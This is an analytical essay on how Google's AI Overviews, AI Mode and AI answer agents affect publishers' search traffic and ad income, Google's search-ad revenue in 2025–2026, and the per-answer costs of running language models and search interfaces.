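Publishers have reported larger losses than any of these studies would predict. Many of the figures come from Chartbeat, a company that measures visits to thousands of publishers' sites. University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* gives Chartbeat's figure for more than 2,500 news sites, and *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives a later one for hundreds of publishers. *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic* (Rijo, 2026) reports what Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, PCMag and other sites, told investors.

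| Sites | Period | Change in traffic from Google Search |
|---|---|---|
| Over 2,500 news sites | November 2024 to November 2025 | −33% |
| Hundreds of publishers | July 2025 to July 2026 | −40% |
| Ziff Davis | Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | about −37% |

AI Overviews are unlikely to account for all of this. In the experiment, they removed about 16% of all organic clicks, compared with Google without them. They were already common in July 2025, so only their spread since then can have contributed to the 40% fall over the following year. A publisher that mostly answers informational questions will lose more than the average site. But even if every search that led to it now produced an AI Overview, the experiment's estimate implies that it would lose 40% of its clicks in total, including any lost before July 2025. AI Mode, chatbots, changes in Google's ranking and a quieter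 news year could each explain some of the rest.

Other publishers report much smaller losses. Xu and colleagues cite a survey of premium publishers by the trade body Digital Content Next, in which the median fall in Google traffic was 10% over eight weeks in mid-2025. Twice as many publishers reported a fall as a gain.

Small sites have lost the largest share of their search traffic. According to Chartbeat figures in Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026), traffic from search engines fell over two years by 60% for sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, 47% for medium-sized sites and 22% for sites with more than 100,000. Small sites, such as a hobbyist's guide to fishing reels, have fewer readers who would go directly to them without using Google.

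Publishers can lose search traffic and still keep most of their total traffic. Total page views across Chartbeat's publishers fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025, which Axios considers normal for a year without major elections. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) shows a steeper fall in American visits to top news sites, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026, but November 2024 was the month of a presidential election.

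Some reports instead give search's share of traffic. This share can fall because other sources have grown, so a drop doesn't by itself show that search engines sent fewer readers, as Southern (2026) warns in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*. The share also differs widely between regions. In the second quarter of 2026, it fell by five percentage points in Latin America, Southern Europe and Southeast Asia but rose from 41% to 48% in Africa, according to PPC Land.

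Search Engine Land's *Google traffic to news publishers is steady, but it isn’t traditional Search* reports that search supplied 19% of traffic to 565 American and British news publishers in July 2025, little changed since 2019. That figure includes Google Discover, a feed of articles that Google shows people without a search. Discover had come to supply more of this traffic than searches did, so visits from searches could have fallen even though the total held steady.

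Individual cases are harder to interpret. Business Insider lost 55% of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025 and cut 21% of its staff, according to UCLA Anderson Review. AI Overviews became standard in the US only in May 2024, so they cannot explain the first two years of that period. *AI Overviews cut a French site's daily clicks from 750 to 400* (Rijo, 2026) gives Google's click data for five sites. Clicks to a second French site fell from about 80 a day to 25, but two of the five sites held steady.

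### Google's reply

Google disputes that publishers are losing much of value. According to PPC Land, Liz Reid, who runs Google's search products, has said that clicks made after seeing an AI Overview are "higher-quality clicks", from people more likely to buy something and to stay longer on the site. On this view, the summary mainly removes visits by people who would have glanced at the page and left.

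Agarwal and Sen tested part of this claim. If AI Overviews removed mainly worthless visits, the remaining visits should have looked better on average than those of people who saw no summaries. The researchers compared how often people pressed the back button, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they stayed, and found no meaningful difference on any of the three. They could not see purchases, however, and Sen told Seufert that Google may be measuring a later outcome, such as sales.

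Google also argues that AI Overviews make searching easier, so people search more and publishers may gain traffic overall. More searches can make up for fewer clicks per search. Offsetting a 16% drop in clicks per search would take about 19% more searches.

In the experiment, people who saw AI Overviews made 98 searches each over the two weeks, five more than those who didn't. That difference could easily be chance, though the margin of error is wide enough to include a rise of 19%. But the researchers also counted each person's total clicks, which include clicks from any extra searches. People who saw AI Overviews made about 16 organic clicks each on the affected searches, compared with between 23 and 24 for those who didn't.

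Google and the publishers could both be right about total clicks if they are shifting from publishers to other sites. Chartbeat's customers are mostly publishers, while Google also sends people to shops, forums and government sites. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study that found more comments and commenters in communities on Reddit, a large discussion site, after AI Overviews arrived. Reddit is among the sources that the summaries cite most often, but its gains don't help publishers such as the ski magazine.

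### From a lost click to lost income

A lost visit reduces a publisher's ad income only if the page carries ads. Xu and colleagues found display ads on at least 50.6% of the pages that AI Overviews cited. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan collected typical figures for pages with ads, which have an average of 5.22 ad slots. Between 75% and 90% of these slots sell. Advertisers pay $3.28 to $9.37 per thousand impressions, and the publisher keeps 70%.

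Suppose that without AI Overviews, the ski magazine would get 100,000 visits a month from Google, half of them from searches that now show an AI Overview. Each visitor reads one page. The magazine sells 80% of its ad places at $6 per thousand impressions.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Visits from affected searches | 100,000 × 50% | 50,000 |
| Visits lost | 50,000 × 39.8% | 19,900 |
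| Impressions lost | 19,900 × 5.22 × 80% | about 83,100 |
| Advertisers' payments lost | 83,100 ÷ 1,000 × $6 | about $499 |
| Magazine's income lost | $499 × 70% | about $349 |

Without AI Overviews, the same visits would have earned the magazine about $1,754 a month, so it loses a fifth of its ad income from search. The loss would be about $179 a month at the lowest rate Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan give, and about $613 at the highest. If half of the magazine's readers come from search and the others bring in as much per visit, its total ad income falls by a tenth, while the cost of having someone read forty insurance policies stays the same.

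Each lost visit is worth less than 2 cents here, under half of the roughly 4.5 cents that Google earns on an average search. It might be worth even less at a large news company. Rijo reports that the chief executive of USA TODAY Co., formerly Gannett, told investors that advertisers pay the least per impression for readers who come from search. But a visitor may also read a second page, sign up for a newsletter or eventually subscribe, and display-ad rates don't include the value of any of that.

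Company accounts are consistent with a loss of this kind, though they also reflect other factors. Ziff Davis said in late 2025 that 35% of its revenue depended on traffic and that half of this traffic came from search, according to Digiday's *Publishers swap traffic angst for strategy in Q3 earnings*. About 17.5% of its revenue was therefore exposed to a fall in search traffic. Losing 37% of that revenue would cut the total by 6.5%. Total revenue fell by 5.6% in the third quarter of 2026, but the match is partly coincidence, since one of the company's health sites was also losing market share.

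At USA TODAY Co., the advertising that depends most on search visitors fell by 32%. The company blamed fewer visits from search, but also the loss of an advertising partner and a new Google policy against sites that interfere with the browser's back button.

### When a program opens the page

When an answer agent reads the ski magazine's comparison for someone, the ads on the page may never load.

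A person's browser first downloads a page's text and layout, then runs small programs embedded in the page. Some of these contact an ad exchange, which auctions each ad space while the page loads. The winning ad appears, and measurement software records an impression. An agent that needs only the text can stop after the first download. If it does, no auction takes place and the site has no ad impression to sell.

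Other agents operate a full browser, scrolling and clicking as a person would, for example to fill in a form for an insurance quote. The auctions then run and the ads load. Whether the magazine gets paid depends largely on whether the ad companies recognize the visitor as a program. They try to filter out automated visits, which the industry calls invalid traffic, so an agent that identifies itself should earn the magazine nothing. An agent that looks like an ordinary Chrome user may get past the filter. A common industry standard counts a display ad as viewable if at least half of it is on the screen for one second, and an agent's browser can meet that condition even if no person sees the ad.

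An ad on the page could still affect what such an agent does. Its model may receive the ad with the rest of the page, and an insurer's ad that shows a price is relevant to the task of finding cheap ski insurance. If the agent follows the link, the insurer pays for a click that no person made, although a person may end up buying the policy. If such clicks rarely led to sales, advertisers would bid less for every visitor they couldn't tell apart from an agent, and the magazine would earn less from its human readers too.

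Agents also fetch pages far more often than they send readers to them. Google's crawler can fetch an article once and use the copy for thousands of searches, while an agent often fetches it again for each new question. Communications of the ACM's *Answer Engines Redefine Search* quotes Toshit Panigrahi, head of TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access. He said Google might crawl a publisher's articles 1,000 times a day, while AI applications might open them tens of thousands of times.

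In the first quarter of 2025, according to TollBit, Google's traditional search supplied 85% of the visits that publishers received from other sites, and AI search engines supplied 0.04%. Google sent about 2,100 visitors for every one from an AI search engine. If AI programs fetched ten times as many pages as Google, an estimate based on Panigrahi's round numbers, they fetched about 21,000 times as many pages for each visitor they sent.

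That ratio is a rough figure from early 2025, and it comes from a company that profits from the problem. It has probably improved since. Axios reports that visits from ChatGPT to Chartbeat's publishers more than tripled during 2025, although chatbots still supplied less than 1% of the page views that came from other sites. Even if AI companies sent ten times as many visitors for the same number of fetches, they would take about 2,000 times as many pages per visitor as Google.

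However, the number of pages an agent fetches can differ from the number of visits publishers lose. If an agent reads ten pages about ski insurance for someone who would have opened three, ten publishers record a fetch but only three lose a reader. If the agent answers from a stored copy, a publisher may lose a reader without recording a fetch. A publisher that charges for each fetch would therefore be paid for some visits it would never have received, but not for all the visits it lost.

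## What AI answers do to the search engine's own ad revenue

Google's income from search ads grew faster each quarter from early 2025 to early 2026, while publishers were losing visitors from Google. If the third step of the argument held for Google, that income would be falling by now. But its growth slowed sharply in the third quarter of 2026, and Google gave AI Mode as one of the reasons.

### Seven quarters of results

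The table uses Alphabet's quarterly and annual reports (Alphabet 2025, 2026). The latest click and price figures come from *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo 2026). Each percentage is the change from the same quarter a year earlier. Those marked "about" come from subtracting figures for shorter periods from figures for longer ones, and could be off by a percentage point or two.

| Quarter | Search revenue | Growth | Sponsored clicks | Cost per click |
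|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $50.7 billion | 10% | about +2% | about +8% |
| Q2 2025 | $54.2 billion | 12% | +4% | +8% |
| Q3 2025 | $56.6 billion | 15% | +7% | +7% |
| Q4 2025 | $63.1 billion | 17% | about +10% | about +6% |
| Q1 2026 | $60.4 billion | 19% | +13% | +5% |
| Q2 2026 | $63.3 billion | 17% | +13% | +3% |
| Q3 2026 | $63.35 billion | 12% | +8% | +4% |

Most of the growth in ad revenue came from higher prices in early 2025 and from extra clicks a year later. If a search engine were losing its ad audience to AI, clicks would fall and higher prices would make up for them.

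In the *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Alphabet's chief executive, Pichai (2026), linked the 19% growth in search revenue to AI Overviews and AI Mode, which he said were bringing people back to Google more often. Alphabet notes that exchange rates also raised search revenue that quarter.

In the third quarter of 2026, clicks rose 8% and the price of a click rose 4%. Together these imply revenue growth of 12.3%, which differs from the reported 12.0% because of rounding. Search revenue for the first nine months was $187.0 billion, up $25.6 billion from the same period in 2025.

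### How higher prices can hide fewer ads

Alphabet reports changes in clicks and prices for ads on Google's own pages, but not in the number of ads people see there. That number could fall for some time without reducing revenue. Suppose 1,000 searches show 1,000 ads, people click 2% of them, and each click costs $1. Google earns $20. A year later, the same searches show 800 ads, but Google has dropped the least relevant ones, so people click 2.5%. If each click now costs $1.10, Google earns $22.

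The average price per click can rise even when no advertiser pays more. In the ski insurance auction, Alder pays $3.60 a click for first place and Birch pays $3.33 for second, an average of $3.54. If an AI answer left room for only one ad, Alder would still pay $3.60, so the average would rise to $3.60. But Google would earn 18 cents per search instead of 23. Birch might then bid more for the remaining place, which would recover part of the lost revenue.

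This kind of offset is easiest to see on the outside sites and apps where Google sells ads, because Alphabet does report impressions there. Impressions fell by 5% in the third quarter of 2025, then by 9%, 12% and 14% in the first three quarters of 2026. In the latest quarter, the price per impression rose 14%. Together these changes imply a 2% fall in revenue, but *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports a 1.4% rise. Rounding is too small to explain the gap, so impressions and price per impression probably don't account for all the revenue from these sites and apps.

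Revenue for the whole network can hold steady while revenue for websites falls. According to Rijo, Google's AdSense, which places ads on websites, shrank in the third quarter, while AdMob, which places ads in apps, grew. If ads in apps cost more than ads on websites, the average price rises simply because apps supply a larger share of the impressions, and the ski magazine would gain nothing from that increase.

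Google's ad network matters much more to publishers than to Google. The network brought in $7.45 billion in the quarter, compared with $63.35 billion from search, and Google passes most of the network revenue on to publishers. A fall in network impressions is therefore weak evidence about ads on Google's own results pages.

### Whether people click fewer ads per search

The five-year high in search growth came in the third quarter of 2026, but Pichai didn't give the rate, as Abu-Fadel notes. Without that rate, nobody outside the company can work out how many sponsored clicks an average search produces. Sponsored clicks rose 8%, so clicks per search fell if searches grew by more than 8%. Revenue per search fell if searches grew by more than 12%.

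| If searches grew by | Sponsored clicks per search | Revenue per search |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +2.9% | +6.7% |
| 8% | no change | +3.7% |
| 12% | −3.6% | no change |
| 15% | −6.1% | −2.6% |
| 20% | −10.0% | −6.7% |

Even the true growth rate would leave some doubt, because Alphabet's count of sponsored clicks, like its search revenue line, includes some ads outside search and could rise or fall for reasons unrelated to search. It is also unclear whether Google counts each follow-up question in an AI Mode conversation as a new search. If it does, the number of searches can grow quickly without people having more things to look up.

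Search growth was at a five-year high in the third quarter, so it must have been faster than in the second. Growth in sponsored clicks meanwhile fell from 13% to 8%. Whatever the exact rates, the yearly change in clicks per search was therefore at least about four points worse in the third quarter than in the second. It may have gone from a rise to a smaller rise or to a fall.

A fall in average sponsored clicks per search would not necessarily reduce Google's revenue. Suppose the example user still makes the usual 200 searches and also asks AI Mode 20 questions about history, which carry no ads. Sponsored clicks and revenue per search both fall by 9%, but Google still earns $9 a month from that user.

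### Why growth slowed in the third quarter

An analyst asked on the October earnings call why faster growth in searches had not led to faster revenue growth. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, replied that growth in AI Mode "had an impact because of the lower monetization we were seeing in AI Mode" (Ehsan, *Google Admits Its AI Search Makes Less Money Than Regular Search*, 2026). An AI Mode query therefore earned less than an ordinary search, but Google did not reveal how much less (TechSpot, *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%*, 2026).

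Schindler said exchange rates, not AI Mode, were the largest single reason growth had slowed since the second quarter. He said retailers in the Asia-Pacific region had also suffered when the European Union ended its "de minimis" customs-duty exemption for cheap parcels, and media and entertainment companies were spending less on ads after the football World Cup had raised their spending in the second quarter.

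Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, also pointed to a harder comparison for the latest quarter, because growth had already picked up in late 2025. She put the effect at about three points.

Yearly growth in search revenue fell from 16.8% in the second quarter of 2026 to 12.0% in the third. Growth over two years gives a rough check on the cause. It fell from 30.4% to 28.3%. If it had stayed at 30.4%, third-quarter revenue would have been about $64.4 billion, 13.9% more than a year earlier. So the harder comparison with the year-earlier quarter explains about three points of the slowdown, as Ashkenazi said, and everything else explains about two, or $1.1 billion.

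That two-point drop in growth combines the effects of exchange rates, the Asian retailers, the World Cup and AI Mode. If all four reduced growth and exchange rates had the largest effect, AI Mode reduced it by less than one point. But the drop is a net figure, and extra searches were probably adding revenue at the same time. If so, AI Mode may have reduced growth by more than that.

Exchange rates also don't fit the click and price figures well. A weaker euro reduces the dollar value of a click that Google sells in euros, but it doesn't make people click less. Alphabet lists exchange rates as a cause of changes in cost per click, but not in the number of clicks. Yet growth in cost per click rose from 3% to 4% between the second and third quarters, and the whole slowdown was in clicks. Two-year growth in clicks also slowed, from about 18% to 16%, while two-year growth in cost per click stayed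 at about 11%.

Schindler could still be right if something else was pushing prices up. The Asian retailers might have been buying large numbers of cheap clicks, for example. Losing those clicks would have reduced the total number and raised the average price, hiding the effect of exchange rates. But a move to AI Mode, which has fewer ads to click, would also have reduced the number of clicks, so AI Mode may have mattered more than its place in Schindler's list suggests.

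Search revenue missed analysts' forecast of $64.85 billion by $1.5 billion, according to Ehsan, and Alphabet's shares fell nearly 10% within hours. By the close on 29 October they were down 12.6%, a loss of almost $500 billion in market value, according to Abu-Fadel. The drop is a poor measure of what investors thought of AI Mode, because they got other news the same day. Profit per share was well below forecasts, partly because of an $8.7 billion loss on Alphabet's investments in other companies. Alphabet had also spent $51.4 billion on data centers and other assets in three months, $9.1 billion more than its operations brought in.

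### AI Overviews and AI Mode

Google has not described a similar gap for AI Overviews. On earnings calls in 2025, Schindler said they earned money at about the same rate as ordinary search. In July 2026 he was less specific, describing their earnings as encouraging even as they spread to more commercial queries (PPC Land, 2026).

Much of the difference comes from page layout. A page with an AI Overview keeps its usual places for ads, which is consistent with the field experiment, where sponsored clicks stayed flat. In AI Mode, Google has to find new places for ads in or around the answer.

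AI Overviews also put little ad revenue at risk at first, because most of them appeared on informational searches, which earn little from ads. Searches for dishwashers or insurance earn more, and AI Overviews have only begun to appear on many of them.

It may soon be difficult to separate the earnings of AI Overviews from those of AI Mode. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, described them as "one seamless search experience". If someone reads an AI Overview about ski insurance, asks a follow-up question in AI Mode and then clicks an ad, Google could credit the revenue to either product.

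### Extra questions and replaced searches

Schindler defended AI Mode by saying that most of its queries are "incremental", meaning that people would not otherwise have made them on Google. This is in tension with his explanation of the slowdown, because extra queries don't reduce revenue even if they earn nothing. AI Mode can only have held back growth if some of its queries replaced searches that would have earned more.

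Both statements can be true if most AI Mode questions are additional but a sizable minority replace ordinary searches. Suppose 40 of every 100 AI Mode questions replace searches that would each have earned the average 4.5 cents. Google would lose $1.80 in search revenue. To break even, it would have to earn 1.8 cents on each of the 100 questions, or 40% of what an ordinary search earns. If it earned less, AI Mode would reduce its revenue even though most of the questions are new.

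The break-even level is much higher if the searches that move to AI Mode are about shopping. The example user's 40 shopping searches earn Google about 22 cents each, or nearly $9 a month, so AI Mode would have to earn twice as much per question as an average search does now. If ten of those searches moved to a format that earns half as much, Google would lose about $1.10 of the $9.

Google has not published what share of AI Mode questions replace ordinary searches or how much ad revenue those searches would have earned. These two figures would be far more useful for predicting its ad revenue than the total number of searches.

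### From free clicks to sponsored ones

Some of the growth in sponsored clicks may be clicks that advertisers used to get for free. Suppose Alder's page came first in the unpaid results for "ski insurance". When Google puts a summary above it, fewer people reach the page. Alder may then buy an ad to win them back, and Google earns money on visits it used to send for free.

The broad trends are compatible with this. Sponsored clicks rose 13% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while Chartbeat's figures show publishers losing 40% of their traffic from Google Search in the year to July. But newspapers and advertisers such as insurers mostly get their visitors from different searches, so people who stopped opening articles about, for example, the Thirty Years' War mostly did not click ads instead.

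Ads can also receive a larger share of clicks without receiving more clicks. In the field experiment, ads received about 3% of all clicks when the AI Overview was hidden and 5% when it was shown, but about two clicks per hundred searches in both cases. The share rose because organic clicks fell, not because users moved from unpaid results to ads.

The experiment is evidence against the idea that people switch to ads as soon as a summary appears. It could not test whether advertisers respond by buying more ads, because it changed what only a few hundred people saw for two weeks. Alder would not have noticed a change that small, so it would not have raised its budget in response. Any such increase in ad buying would build up over months and across the whole market.

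Alphabet's accounts also don't show how many free clicks have turned into paid ones. They combine text ads with shopping ads, which show a product's picture and price, in a single count of clicks. Alphabet attributes revenue growth to more searches, higher spending by advertisers and better ad formats, without giving the size of each. Some free clicks have probably turned into paid ones, particularly for companies that sell something.

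If this is happening on a large scale, AI answers may be raising Google's ad income for now at the expense of advertisers. That increase is limited, because an insurer that once got half its customers from unpaid results and now pays for nearly all of them has less profit left to spend on the next click.

### A temporary gap or a lasting one

Google expects AI Mode's earnings to catch up. Schindler told investors that many AI Mode queries are "upper funnel", a marketing term for the stage when someone is still working out what to buy. Ads shown then might influence a choice that an ordinary search ad would come too late to affect. As Ehsan points out, though, such queries usually lead to fewer direct sales, so advertisers may pay less until Google can show that the ads work.

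Part of the gap should close simply as ads reach more of AI Mode. On the same call, Schindler announced that Google was extending AI Mode ads to more countries and, in the US, to later turns of a conversation. Questions asked in countries without these ads earn no ad revenue but still count in the average for the third quarter of 2026. The average therefore understates what AI Mode can earn once ads are available everywhere.

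The early years of mobile search are a hopeful precedent. In the early 2010s, advertisers paid less for a click on a phone than on a computer, because phone screens were small and many shops' websites were awkward to use on them. Google's average cost per click fell for several years, but the number of clicks grew fast enough to keep revenue rising. Shops then rebuilt their sites for phones, and mobile advertising became a very large business.

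AI Mode resembles mobile search in that people use it for additional questions and advertisers have yet to learn how to use it. But on a phone, someone looking for ski insurance still got a list of links, with ads at the top, and had to open one to learn about the policies. AI Mode may compare the policies itself, so the ad has to compete with an answer that already gives much of the information the advertiser would have provided. Shops could fix a bad mobile page, but they can do little about customers who don't need to click. The price of a click also fell during the shift to phones while clicks grew quickly, whereas in the third quarter of 2026 the price kept rising and growth in clicks slowed.

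In *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, Forrester (2026) argues, more pessimistically, that use of AI Mode is growing faster than its revenue, and that all but one of Google's reasons for the slowdown are temporary. Exchange rates and the World Cup will stop affecting the year-on-year comparison within about a year, but a move to a format that earns less per question would keep contributing to the slowdown for as long as people kept switching to it.

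The gap will probably narrow without closing completely. Much of AI Mode still has no ads, which leaves room for growth, and Google has the insurers' bids and long experience of selling ads. But it cannot fill AI Mode with ads as freely as it could once fill a results page, because ChatGPT is now an easy alternative. Google's search revenue would still grow even if the gap lasted, provided that most AI Mode questions are extra searches and shopping searches mostly stay where they are.

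The results for the fourth quarter of 2026 may look worse than they are because the same quarter of 2025 was strong. If revenue is again 28.3% above its level two years earlier, it will reach about $69.3 billion, and yearly growth will drop to about 10% even if the underlying business has not slowed further. Growth well below 10% would make the pessimistic view more plausible, especially if growth in sponsored clicks slowed again while searches kept rising quickly.

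## What it costs to answer a question

Google's AI Mode earned less per question than ordinary search in 2026. An AI answer also costs more to produce, because it often takes several searches and adds the cost of running a language model.

### The price of an eight-page answer

AI companies charge for their models by the token, a word fragment that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Tokens that the model writes cost more than tokens it reads. Search services charge per call, which usually means one query sent to their index. This gives a simple formula:

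cost per answer = search calls × price per call + tokens read × input price + tokens written × output price

The formula leaves out the cost of downloading pages because it is so small. Downloading eight pages of 100 kilobytes each, at ten cents a gigabyte, costs less than a hundredth of a cent. The formula also leaves out any fees that publishers charge.

Suppose answering the question about ski insurance takes three search calls, reading eight pages of 2,000 tokens each, and writing a 500-token answer. OpenAI charges $10 per 1,000 search calls, or 1 cent each. Its cheapest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, costs $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written, according to eesel AI's *GPT-6 Astra pricing*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 and $40 for a leading model. The table uses OpenAI's search price for both models.

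| Part of the answer | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 search calls | 3.00 cents | 3.00 cents |
| 16,000 tokens read | 0.32 cents | 12.80 cents |
| 500 tokens written | 0.06 cents | 2.00 cents |
| Total | 3.38 cents | 17.80 cents |

Searching makes up almost nine-tenths of the cost with the small model. With the leading model, reading the pages makes up nearly three-quarters.

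The assumed amount of reading is moderate. According to *Flagship models*, OpenAI bills a flat 8,000 tokens of search text per call for two older small models, which would be 24,000 tokens for three calls. The assumed amount of writing is probably too low for a leading model, which often reasons at length before it answers. Google, for example, bills these "thinking tokens" as output. Another 2,000 tokens of reasoning would add 8 cents to the Fable answer and a quarter of a cent to the Luna one.

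These are list prices, though, and a company that runs its own model pays only for the computing. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra, its leading model in September 2026, at half price through its slower "Batch" and "Flex" services, according to CloudZero, a firm that helps companies manage cloud costs. The computing therefore probably costs OpenAI much less than the full price.

### Compared with what a search earns

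The small model's answer costs 3.4 cents, a little less than the roughly 4.5 cents Google earns on an average search. The leading model's answer costs about four times that average. But a question about the Thirty Years' War earns nothing from ads, so even the small model's answer loses money. A shopping search earns about 22 cents, enough to pay for the leading model's answer. One answer may also replace several searches, in which case its cost should be compared with the income from all of them.

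Google has a large cost advantage because it owns its index. At the May 2026 list price for its small Flash-Lite model, reading the eight pages and writing the answer costs about 0.48 cents. A developer who buys Google's search results for the same model pays another 4.2 cents for the three queries. The developer's total of 4.7 cents is slightly more than Google's average revenue per search.

If Google wrote a new summary for half of its 5 trillion searches a year, at 0.48 cents each, it would spend about $12 billion, or 5% of its 2025 search revenue. The real cost is probably lower, since Google doesn't pay its own list prices and can reuse summaries for common queries. A rival that pays another company for search results can afford to lose much less on answers that carry no ads.

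### A task that reads 100 pages

The holidaymaker might instead ask for a comparison of every ski policy on sale in the country. If the model makes 30 search calls, reads 100 pages once each and writes a 5,000-token report, the task costs 35 cents with Luna and $2.10 with Fable 5.2.

An agent usually reads in stages, though, and decides after each one what to look for next. The model doesn't retain the earlier stages, so the agent's software resends the whole conversation each time. Oz points out in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs* that the cost then grows with the square of the session's length. With ten pages per stage, the model reads 20,000 tokens in the first stage, 40,000 in the second and 200,000 in the tenth, for a total of 1.1 million tokens over 100 pages. A 200-page task would need 4.2 million, nearly four times as many.

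AI companies reduce this cost by caching text the model has already processed and charging less to reuse it. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for cached text with Fable 5.2, a fortieth of the normal input price.

| How the model reads the 100 pages | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Once | $0.35 | $2.10 |
| In ten stages, without caching | $0.53 | $9.30 |
| In ten stages, with caching | $0.36 | $2.28 |

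OpenAI charges 25% more than the normal input price to store text with GPT-6 Astra, and a surcharge of that size would add 40 cents to the Fable figure. OpenAI also charges a higher rate for the whole request if it exceeds 272,000 tokens, or about 136 of these pages.

### What the example user would have to pay

The example user asks 200 questions a month and brings an ad-funded search engine about $9. The break-even price for a subscription depends mostly on how many questions go to the leading model.

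| How the agent answers the 200 questions | Break-even price per month |
|---|---|
| All with Luna | $6.76 |
| 196 with Luna, 4 as 100-page tasks with Fable 5.2 | $15.74 |
| 160 with Luna, the 40 shopping questions with Fable 5.2 | $12.53 |
| All with Fable 5.2 | $35.60 |

Advertising revenue at the worldwide average would cover only the cheapest of these. Revenue from an American user, roughly estimated at $22 a month, would cover all but the most expensive. It therefore makes sense for an agent to send easy questions to a small model and reserve the leading model for questions where a better answer is worth another 14 cents.

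These prices cover only searching and running the model. A company also has to pay its staff, train new models and answer questions from people who don't pay.

Users who run the model on their own hardware avoid the charge for tokens, but they still need search results. With a small model, avoiding that charge saves less than half a cent of the 3.4 cents an answer costs.

### How prices have moved since 2023

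In March 2023, OpenAI launched GPT-4 at $30 per million tokens read and $60 per million written. The standard version could hold only about 8,000 tokens at a time, so it would have had to read the eight pages in batches. The table gives the model's cost for the answer, excluding the searches. The 2025 prices come from Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Vertex AI*, and the Astra prices from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

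| Model | Date of price | Read, per million tokens | Written, per million tokens | Eight-page answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30.00 | $60.00 | 51 cents |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Mid-2025 | $0.075 | $0.30 | 0.14 cents |
| Newer Flash-Lite | May 2026 | $0.25 | $1.50 | 0.48 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Autumn 2026 | $0.20 | $1.20 | 0.38 cents |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10.00 | $50.00 | 18.5 cents |
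| Claude Fable 5.2 | Late 2026 | $8.00 | $40.00 | 14.8 cents |

Answering a question with Luna costs less than a hundredth of what it cost with GPT-4 in 2023. The price of the best available model has fallen much more slowly, because AI companies keep replacing it with a more capable one at a high price. However, Anthropic cut prices by a fifth between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

Prices for cheap models have recently risen. Google's newer Flash-Lite costs more than three times as much per token read as the 2025 version, and five times as much per token written. It is presumably better, but an agent that only needs a short summary may not benefit much. Google has also announced that it will double the price of another model on 1 January 2027.

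Search prices have not fallen with model prices. In mid-2025, Google charged $35 per 1,000 prompts for search, however many queries each prompt needed. It now charges $14 per 1,000 queries. The search cost has therefore fallen 60% for an answer that needs one query, but risen 20% for one that needs three.

The cost of an answer can also rise while model prices fall, because agents read more. If the price of the leading model halved and agents tripled their work on each question, to nine search calls and 24 pages, an answer would cost about 29 cents, up from 17.8. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters in September 2026 that "pricing tokens doesn't make any sense" and that buyers should look at the price of a finished task.

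An agent can also save money by giving the model less text. If its software picked out only the 500 most relevant tokens from each page, the Fable answer would cost 8.2 cents, though the model might miss an exclusion further down a policy. Agents can also store answers to common questions. Google has said that 15% of each day's queries are new, so an agent could in principle reuse earlier work for most of the others, at the risk of giving someone an old price.

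These savings reduce the cost of the model far more than the cost of searching. The small model's three search calls would still cost 3 cents even if the model were free.

### Who owns an index

Few companies have an index that covers much of the web. Google and Microsoft own the largest in the West, and Brave has a smaller one. Yandex in Russia and Baidu in China run their own. Many other search engines and answer agents buy results from one of these companies.

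Google's index appears to be at least ten times as large as its nearest rival's, according to Tech Policy Press' *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect*. Google can maintain a larger index partly because it has more users, whose searches and clicks help it decide which pages matter and which to fetch again. In the US, it receives about 90% of queries and Microsoft's Bing about 6%. Bing would need 17 years to collect as much user data as Google collects in 13 months.

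The gap matters most for unusual questions, because a search engine learns little about, say, which insurer covers ski touring in Georgia if none of its users has ever asked. An expert for the US government and the states that sued Google found that 93% of a sample of queries had reached only Google, and about 5% only Bing.

An index also costs about the same to run however many searches it serves. Suppose it costs $5 billion a year, an invented figure. Each search would then cost a tenth of a cent for a company handling 5 trillion searches a year, and 5 cents for one handling 100 billion. The smaller company would do better to pay OpenAI's price of 1 cent per call. Owning an index would become cheaper above 500 billion calls a year, which ChatGPT would pass if OpenAI's claim to a fifth of Google's search volume is right.

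### What search interfaces charge

Many small search engines and AI companies relied on an interface that let developers buy plain lists of Bing results. Microsoft closed it on 11 August 2025. The replacement, Grounding with Bing Search, cost at least 40% more. It passes results to an AI model on Microsoft's cloud service instead of giving developers the raw list. Some large customers, including the search engine DuckDuckGo, kept their separate contracts.

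| Search service | Price per 1,000 | What counts as one |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10 | A call, with the text charged separately |
| OpenAI, preview version for non-reasoning models | $25 | A call, with the text included |
| Google | $14 | A query, after 5,000 free each month |
| Google, mid-2025 | $35 | A prompt, with any number of queries |
| Grounding with Bing Search, 2025 | $35 | A call |

Google's free allowance would cover about eight people like the example user. Each additional user like this would cost $8.40 a month in search fees, almost as much as an ad-funded engine earns from them.

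The closure showed the risk of renting a search index from a competitor. Microsoft sells its own answer agent, Copilot, and Google has AI Mode and Gemini. Either company can raise its search prices or change how customers may use the results, unless a contract or a court prevents it.

### Paying to be the default

An answer agent also has to win users. Google pays Apple, Samsung, the browser maker Mozilla and others to make it the default search engine on their phones and browsers. These payments totaled $26.3 billion in 2021, according to evidence from Google's US antitrust trial, which also showed that Apple receives 36% of the ad revenue from Google searches in its Safari browser.

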